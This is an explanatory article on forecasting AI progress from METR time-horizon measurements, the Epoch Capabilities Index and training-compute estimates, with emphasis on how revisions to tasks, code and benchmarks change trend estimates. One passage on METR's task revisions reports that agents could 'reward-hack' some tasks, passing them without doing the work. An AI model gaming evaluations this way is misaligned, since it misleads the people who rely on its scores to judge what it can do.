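# Forecasting AI capability and compute trends when the newest data are unusual or still being revised

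## What is being forecast, and why the newest figures are the weakest

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) extrapolate a trend. The forecaster plots a measurement of each notable model against its release date, fits a line through the points and extends it. The measurements describe either what models can do or how much computing power goes into them. Two well-known capability series come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. For computing power, forecasters follow the training compute of single models and the total stock of AI chips.

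The newest measurements matter most to such a forecast because the trend line extends from their end of the data. They also tend to be the least reliable because of how people produce each figure.

### Time horizons

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, that let it act over many steps. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it would succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent takes. On tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

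Each data point is based on a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a three-second question about which file is a shell script to projects of eight hours or more, such as making a trading simulator run 30 times faster. METR pays experienced professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If a task has no successful time, a researcher estimates one. The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

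That gives a list of success rates for tasks of different lengths, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to it:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When $t = h$ the expression inside the sigmoid is zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other reliability:

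$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% reliability, the bracketed term is one quarter. Kwa and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, has a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% reliability and about 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a slope of about 1. With that slope, the curve predicts that the model has roughly a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

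So a single dot on METR's chart summarizes more than a thousand attempts in one number. METR calculates an interval for that number by bootstrapping, which means it resamples the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times, refits the curve each time and records how much $h$ varies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most other capability data come from benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of test problems. One benchmark cannot support a long trend. Epoch AI points out that scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish weaker models from stronger ones, and that models now pass through the informative middle range quickly.

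The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It uses the same kind of curve as a time horizon:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability (ECI) of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the fitted curve gives an expected score of 25% at an ECI of 140 and 72% at 150. Epoch AI infers the difficulties from the scores of several models tested on the same benchmarks, whereas METR's method requires timing humans.

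To get an ECI score, a model needs four or more benchmark results that are neither below 10% nor above 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI then estimates all model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes together, and scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An ECI score is therefore relative to other models, and it can change when Epoch AI adds new models or benchmarks, even if nobody has retested the old model.

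Points on this scale have no natural meaning, but according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If that ratio still holds, this rise corresponds to a doubling of the horizon about every four months.

### Training compute and chip stocks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each data point is one model's total, which for many leading models is an outsider's estimate. Analysts who know the model's size and the amount of training text commonly assume about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Another common method, for analysts who know the hardware, is to multiply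 the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved, and the length of the training run. Any of these inputs may be a guess, and their errors multiply.

A chip stock is the combined capacity of the AI chips that a company, a country or the world holds on a given date. Analysts estimate it from sales, company accounts and similar evidence. Because a stock accumulates, a mistake about one quarter's deliveries stays in every later total until someone corrects it.

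Some of the earliest quantitative AI forecasts were about compute. Kwa and colleagues cite Amodei and Hernandez's finding that the compute used in AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

### Straight lines and doubling times

If a quantity $y$ grows by the same percentage in each period, then $y = y_0 e^{bt}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln y = \ln y_0 + b\,t$$

This is a straight line with slope $b$, which a forecaster can fit by ordinary regression. The doubling time $T$ follows from asking when the growth factor reaches two: $e^{bT} = 2$, so

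$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{b} \approx \frac{0.693}{b}$$

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date for models from 2019 to early 2025. They estimated that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

There are also practical reasons to use logarithms. Time horizons range from seconds to many hours, so on an ordinary scale the fit would depend almost entirely on the last two or three models. The errors are also mostly proportional, so it is more natural to describe an estimate as within a factor of two than as within three hours. METR compared straight-line, hyperbolic and exponential growth on the data up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fit was clearly best. It rejected a logistic curve, which would level off at a ceiling, because the data showed no sign of slowing yet and small changes in them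 would greatly shift the estimated ceiling. The ECI needs no logarithm because its record already rises roughly in a straight line.

Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast. Growth over twelve months is $2^{12/T}$, with $T$ in months, so a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 8. After two years the factors are 11 and 64. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Going from 40 hours to a work month of 167 hours takes slightly more than two doublings, which is a little over seven months at the 3.6-month pace and more than fourteen at the older seven-month pace.

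The starting date can matter as much as the data. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months, a result they considered too fragile to extrapolate.

### Why the latest points are the least certain

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model passes and longer ones that it fails. METR is most likely to lack those longer tasks when it tests the best new model. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That was twice the previous leader's estimate, but the newsletter Understanding AI noted in April that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. It quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

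At that end of the range, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on data. In a March analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better than the real one, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and so pushed its 50% crossing further out, and the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it. By May, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

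METR has since extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what the suite can measure, but the next strong model will approach the new limit.

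Some of the error does less harm to the trend than the wide intervals suggest, because it affects all models alike. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high together, and the slope hardly changes. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. The problem at the edge of the task suite is different because it affects only the last model or two.

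The ECI shows a milder version of the same pattern. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the newest record holder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is about twice as wide as the one for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). But GPT-4, from March 2023, has a wider interval than either. The scale is probably part of the reason, because Epoch AI fixes it at 130 and 150, and uncertainty grows with distance from those two points in either direction.

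Some data points are missing. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not promise to cover them all. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

### Some terms, with one dataset as the example

Epoch AI's September table illustrates most of the vocabulary forecasters need here. The models that held the record when they came out form a *frontier series*. Epoch AI took its scores on 1 September 2026, and the dataset exactly as it stood that day is a *vintage*. An earlier vintage has OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.75, while the September one has it at 147.51. The drop of 1.24 points is a *revision*, a change between vintages in the recorded value of a past observation. Revisions to time horizons can be much larger. GPT-5's went from 138 to 214 minutes when METR (2026) changed its task suite in January.

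The *forecast origin*, the date of the last data behind the forecast, is 9 June 2026. This is the date of the last record in the September table, although the vintage is twelve weeks later. Extended from that date, Epoch AI's line reaches about 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

An *outlier* is an observation further from the fitted trend than the usual scatter explains. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, 1.6 points above the line, but it is not an outlier because the prediction interval for that date runs from 157.2 to 164.8. A score of 168 would have been an outlier. *Leverage* is how much an observation can move the fitted line because of its position in time. With five evenly spaced releases, raising the last score by ten points adds two points per interval to the slope, while raising the middle score does not change the slope.

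A *trend break* is a lasting change in a trend's level or slope. Epoch AI places one in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The highest score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year, compared with 14 among reasoning models.

### Three readings of a surprising result

Suppose time horizons have been doubling every seven months, and the trend predicts a six-hour horizon for a model released today, but the model is measured at 12 hours. The measurement may be wrong, and the true figure may be six hours. The 12-hour figure may be correct but due to something that will not soon repeat, such as an unusually large training run, after which growth resumes at its old pace from a higher level. Or growth may have sped up some time ago. If the doubling time fell to four months about nine months ago,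 a model released today would have twice the horizon the old trend predicts.

| Reading of the 12-hour result | True level today | Doubling time from now on | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 6 hours | 7 months | 20 hours | 65 hours |
| One-off jump | 12 hours | 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| Faster growth | 12 hours | 4 months | 96 hours | 768 hours |

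All three fit the same twelve-hour data point, but after two years the highest forecast is about twelve times the lowest. An ordinary regression tilts the line part of the way towards the new point, so it matches none of the three. The size of the tilt depends on the number of older points and their dates.

A dispute of this kind broke out in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range around that factor of two at about 1.3 to 3. He concedes that the results of the public models alone could be explained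 by a one-time jump when Mythos, a new line of Anthropic models, arrived, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published chart in several ways and leaned towards a mixture: a substantial jump at Mythos, then growth at about 1.6 times the earlier slope. That fits the points quite well, and it implies a slower future than a plain doubling of the pace would. The case against a pure jump depends on a handful of very recent scores for models that outsiders cannot test.

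## How capability measurements get revised

METR and Epoch AI both revise models' scores long after first publishing them. A score can change by half or more even though the model has not changed. The cause may be a change to the tasks, the human completion times assigned to them, the software that runs the tests, or the statistical analysis. ECI scores also change when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks.

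For a trend forecast, the pattern of the changes in a revision matters more than their size. Changing every time horizon by the same proportion doesn't change the trend's slope. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones, as METR's January 2026 revision did, makes progress look faster even though the models themselves haven't changed.

### From Time Horizon 1 to Time Horizon 1.1

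METR calls its original suite of 170 tasks Time Horizon 1, or TH1. To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total to 228. Only 102 of the original tasks were left unchanged. The new tasks all came from HCAST, a collection that had already supplied many of the originals. METR had left them out of the first version because they had not yet passed its quality checks.

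Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time, and 13 got both. METR mostly changed or dropped tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring code had errors, or an agent could easily "reward-hack" them, meaning pass without doing the work. Such fixes can lower or raise a model's score. Closing a loophole removes passes from models that exploited it, while clearer instructions or a working scorer can give a capable model passes it should already have had.

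The revision also raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This helped narrow the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, down from 6 of the original 14. It used estimated times for the other 26, and the interval does not account for errors in those times.

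METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a lot of work to run with modern tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. These are the models with an estimate under both versions for which METR listed the change:

| Model | TH1, minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
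|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

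At the same time, METR replaced its test software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, with smaller changes for the other three. A model's score can therefore move by about a third with no change to the tasks. Some of that is random variation between sets of attempts, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared them task by task. METR attributes this to the two models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, the program that prompts a model and connects it to its tools.

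METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The change of software doesn't explain the overall pattern. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons in both systems (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example). METR had also run the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model, so Inspect didn't cause its 35% drop.

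### How the revision shortened the doubling time

For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time went from 165 days under TH1 to 131 days under TH1.1. Two models are enough to see how this happens. About 986 days passed between the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the doubling time between two points is

$$T = \frac{\text{days between releases}}{\log_2(h_{\text{new}}/h_{\text{old}})}$$

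Under TH1, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 5.7 doublings at one every 172 days. Under TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings at one every 151 days. Most of the difference comes from the revision to GPT-4's score. Changing only that score would have given a doubling time of 155 days, while changing only Opus 4.5's would have given 167. On a logarithmic scale, taking two minutes off a five-minute horizon counts as much as taking the same percentage off a horizon of many hours.

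METR's regression moves further than these two points do. It uses all the models, including the other GPT-4 version, which dropped 57%, and GPT-5, which rose 55%. METR describes progress under TH1.1 as 20% more rapid. Strictly, the doubling time is about 20% shorter, so the number of doublings per year rises by about 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 rose only from 195.8 to 196.5 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It reused their TH1 values in the new series, and the early end of the trend line depends on those values.

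METR leans towards the view that TH1.1 measured something slightly different from TH1, rather than revealing faster progress. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. In a note on the measure's limitations, also from January, METR (2026) concedes that nobody has defined the underlying population of tasks very well, and that reasonable ways of extending it to longer tasks could give quite different trends. The new estimate of 131 days is within TH1's interval of 129 to 211, but that interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks, so a shift almost to the edge of the interval is rather large.

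Many readers took the revision as news about AI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described METR's much faster estimates of progress as the most relevant part of the update for "AI-watchers", and contrasted them with the old doubling time of seven months. Comparing seven months with the new 131 days mixes two changes. Starting the trend line in 2023 already shortened the doubling time to 165 days on the old data, which accounts for nearly half of the gap. The revision accounts for the rest.

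### The March 2026 correction

METR's next revision fixed a mistake in its code. To fit a model's success curve, METR looks for the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most likely. METR explains that until 3 March 2026 its program had instead been maximizing

$$C\sum_t w_t\big[S_t\ln p_t+(1-S_t)\ln(1-p_t)\big]-\beta^2, \qquad C=10$$

Here $S_t$ is the model's actual success rate on task $t$, $p_t$ is the rate the curve predicts, and the weight $w_t$ keeps a large family of similar tasks from counting too heavily. METR meant to maximize only the sum. The final term is a regularization penalty, which statisticians often use to stop a fit from taking extreme values. It penalized steep curves, so every curve came out a little too flat.

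A curve that is too flat overestimates a strong model's horizon. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than that horizon, so the data mainly determine the curve where the success rate is high, and the 50% point lies at longer task lengths. If the data establish that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is $2 \times 4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 8 hours with a slope of 1 but 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8. For a weak model, the data mainly determine the curve where the success rate is low, so a curve that is too flat underestimates the horizon. If a model succeeds on 20% of half-hour tasks, the same change in slope reduces its horizon from 7.5 minutes to 5.3.

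METR's actual error was smaller than the one in this example. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 80% horizons had been too low for all models. METR fixed the error by raising $C$ from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the program but makes it too small to matter.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February, was the best model on the chart and the closest to the end of the task suite. The newsletter Natural 20 reported its horizon as 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours, and suggested that agents might handle tasks of several weeks by the middle of the year. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR researcher Cotra (2026) gave the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The drop of 2.5 hours is about a quarter of a doubling, or roughly five weeks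 of progress at a 131-day doubling time.

This revision lowered the estimates for the newest models more than those for older ones, so it moved the trend in the opposite direction from January's revision. The TH1.1 column in the table above is therefore also an old vintage. METR's own pages mix vintages too. In May 2026, the question-and-answer part of its time horizon page still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes), the TH1 value, more than three months after TH1.1 had put it at 214 minutes.

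### Human times

TH1.1 changed the human time for 26 existing tasks, and future versions will probably change more, because these times are rough. In March, METR analyzed tasks that several people had completed and concluded that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks with both an estimate and human timings, it found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

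Errors of this size do not cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite. The longest recorded times are disproportionately likely to be too high, for the same reason that the top scorer in an exam has usually had some luck. Most of these tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR's records indicate, and a model that passes them gets too much credit.

METR estimated the effect of errors in its task times in two ways. The cruder method treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. For the other, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), METR added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task times, refitted the horizon each time, and extended the resulting curve backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. SIMEX lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had no substantial effect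 on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5.

METR warns against relying on that number. It could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%, and adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, if METR timed more people on its longest tasks, the newest horizons would probably fall while the older ones stayed about the same. A cut to the latest horizon as large as the SIMEX one would equal nearly three months of growth at a 131-day doubling time.

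### The November 2026 update

None of these repairs addressed the lack of long tasks. METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that the tasks behind the original series had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less. METR's response is TH2, the new suite in Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November. It is a larger change than TH1.1 was, because the tasks differ in kind as well as length.

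The update also covered tests of work that requires judgment and that a program cannot easily score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade the results, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these make the time horizon harder to interpret as a measure of general ability, since the fast growth is in tasks where a machine can check the answer. Human grading is also another source of revisions. A bug in a scoring program affects every run alike, and METR can fix it by rerunning the scorer, but a human grader's standards may drift, and people have to reread old runs to rescore them.

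Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. That is shorter than the TH1.1 estimate of 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than the TH1.1 estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The difference between 110 and 131 days therefore doesn't establish that progress has sped up. The comparison needs the same starting date and, ideally, the same models scored on both suites, as METR provided in January. Press accounts make this harder. Newsroom America's summary of the update says the original plot doubled every four months, but the original paper reported seven months, and four months is close to the TH1.1 figure.

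Nine days later, an outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the November figure at roughly 3.2 to 4.0 months.

The horizons themselves were much less stable. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if four people try a task and three give up, its recorded time is that of the one who finished. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR's noise correction lowers them by a similar amount, so it is hard to say whether today's published horizons are too high or too low. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

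METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the estimated doubling time. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

### When Epoch AI re-estimates its index

ECI scores move even when nobody repairs anything, though Epoch AI's earlier page on the index describes the shifts as slight.

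One reason lies in the two models that anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI first calculates a raw capability $c$ for each model and then stretches the raw scale to fit the anchors:

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\times\frac{c_m-c_{\text{Sonnet}}}{c_{\text{GPT-5}}-c_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Suppose the raw values are 0 for Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.2 for the newest model, which therefore scores 162. GPT-5 then does slightly worse than expected on a new benchmark, and its raw value falls to 1.9. GPT-5 still scores 150 by definition. The newest model rises to 163.7, though there is no new data on it, and a model halfway between the two anchors rises from 140 to 140.5. The trend also gets steeper, so a record that had been rising by 14 points a year would now be rising by 14.7.

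The other reason is that new results change Epoch AI's estimates of how difficult the benchmarks are. If several new models do better on a benchmark than their other scores would suggest, its estimated difficulty will fall, and so will the capability estimates of older models that had done well on it.

Epoch AI now does the whole calculation with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability and each benchmark instead of a single best-fitting value. The published ECI is the mean of the model's range, and the 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic benchmark counts for less. The calculation uses no information about release dates, compute or developers, and it starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability. It therefore does not pull a surprising new model back towards the trend, and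 leaves any smoothing to forecasters.

A change of method like this is less of a problem for the ECI than for time horizons, as long as the forecaster downloads the whole series afresh, because all the scores in one download come from the same calculation. METR's January series, by contrast, had TH1 values for its first three models and TH1.1 values for the rest. Adding a new ECI score from a news item to an old spreadsheet can mix calculations in the same way. For example, an announcement dated 16 September 2026 on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Those scores are rounded and come from that week's calculation.

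A new model's own data also change in the months after release. Some of the first scores come from the developer, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose results that favor their models. Epoch offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. If the developer's scores arrive before the independent ones, a new model's ECI will probably start somewhat high.

### The FrontierMath audit

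Repairs to a single benchmark can be far more drastic than any METR made to its tasks. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The model submits its answer as a short program, and the benchmark compares the program's output with an answer key. If the key is wrong, or the problem's wording does not quite match what its author intended, a correct solution can be marked wrong.

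Epoch AI once thought such errors were uncommon. When it first had experts re-review a random sample, it found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In a later analysis of how much of the benchmark current models could solve, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be safe. The true figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The second version of the benchmark, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12.

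The discovery of errors in 42% of the problems undoes some of Epoch AI's earlier analysis. Epoch had argued that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach, and after subtracting 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond current models. At the higher error rate, faulty problems could in principle account for all the unsolved ones.

Scores rose across the board on FrontierMath v2 and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's announcements. Corrections can change the trend in scores even when they leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a fifth of the problems are broken so that no model can pass them. A weak model that should score 10% then scores 8%, and a strong one that should score 90% scores 72%. The strong model loses 18 points and the weak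 one only 2. A benchmark with this fault makes progress seem to level off as models improve, and repairing it makes recent progress look faster.

Broken items distort measures of high reliability even more. METR cites this as one reason it doesn't publish time horizons at 99% reliability. If 2% of its tasks were broken, even a perfect model could score at most 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

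Epoch AI has rescored some notable older models on the second version, but not all of them. A series that uses new scores where they exist and old ones elsewhere will have a jump caused by the repair.

### What to record about a score

A forecaster can guard against most of these problems by saving a few facts with each number. The record for Claude Opus 4.6, as of 20 March 2026, might look like this.

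| What to record | Entry for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Score, and what it measures | 11 hours 59 minutes, at 50% reliability |
| Interval | 5.3 to 66 hours (95%) |
| Date first published, and date of this value | 20 February 2026; 3 March 2026 |
| Earlier values | About 14.5 hours, before the regularization fix |
| Version of the test | TH1.1, 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours |
| Who ran the test, and with what software | METR, with Inspect |
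| Human timing near the score | 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more |
| Older models scored on the same version | 14 of 33; GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 carried over from TH1 |
| Known problems | Close to the end of the task suite |

The record should also include the exact version and settings of the model. "GPT-4" could refer to either of two rows in METR's revision table, and the scores in those rows changed quite differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the index's 150 mark at GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting, but the current description of the method omits the setting. The score that METR added for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 is for an early version of that model. A copy of the full dataset is worth keeping along with the score. TH1 and TH1.1 can be compared because METR's public repository has the data for both.

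Forecasts need the same care, because the organization whose index is used to settle a question may change its method before the answer is due. The rules of Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* allow for this. The market uses the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026, on whatever version of the index is official by then. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who settles the market may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones. The outcome of a bet on 170 to 175 points therefore depends on any changes Epoch AI makes to its scale as well as on the models.

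## How compute figures get revised

A finished training run used a fixed number of operations, so the published figure for its compute changes mainly when outsiders learn more about the run. A capability score, by contrast, can change because someone changes the test.

### Estimating a training run

The usual count of six operations per parameter per token consists of two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, that gives

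$$C \approx 6ND$$

The hardware method also requires the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30 to 50% for large training runs. Developers rarely report utilization, so Epoch AI counts operations instead where it can.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training run took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. With 40% utilization, the two methods give

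$$6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}$$

$$(30.84\times10^{6}) \times 3600 \times (9.9\times10^{14}) \times 0.4 \approx 4.4\times10^{25}$$

They agree exactly if utilization was about 35%.

It is easy to go much further wrong with a less open developer. Say an analyst overestimates the number of chips by a factor of 1.5, the length of the run by 1.3 and utilization by 1.45, and also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, when the developer used 16-bit. None of these would be a strange mistake, but together they make the estimate 5.7 times too high. Independent errors usually cancel to some extent. If each input is accurate to within a factor $f_i$, the result is accurate to within roughly

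$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2+(\ln f_2)^2+\dots}$$

which is a factor of 2.5 for these four inputs.

Counting operations can go wrong when a model is a mixture of experts, as many recent models are. These models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its compute 18-fold.

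When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, analysts can estimate its compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI does this by fitting an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then finding the compute that would produce the new model's scores. These estimates can't be used to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because they already assume that relationship, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such studies.

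Compute estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high for new models. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given score with less compute, and Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to sixfold. A curve fitted to models a year older would therefore overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of about three. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

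### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its models database one of three grades, which it defines as 90% intervals.

| Grade | Accurate to within a factor of | Range for an estimate of $10^{26}$ | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | $3\times10^{25}$ to $3\times10^{26}$ | The developer reported the figure, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10 | $10^{25}$ to $10^{27}$ | The number format is also unknown |
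| Speculative | 31 | $3\times10^{24}$ to $3\times10^{27}$ | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

GPT-4 is in the bottom row. Epoch AI based its compute estimate on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. The grade describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade indicates.

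A developer's own figure replaces the estimate, and the entry becomes Confident if the other details are also known. Forecasters who keep old copies of the database should also save its documentation, because the definitions can change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it redefined the confidence grades as 90% intervals and, in May 2025, clarified which models it marks as frontier models.

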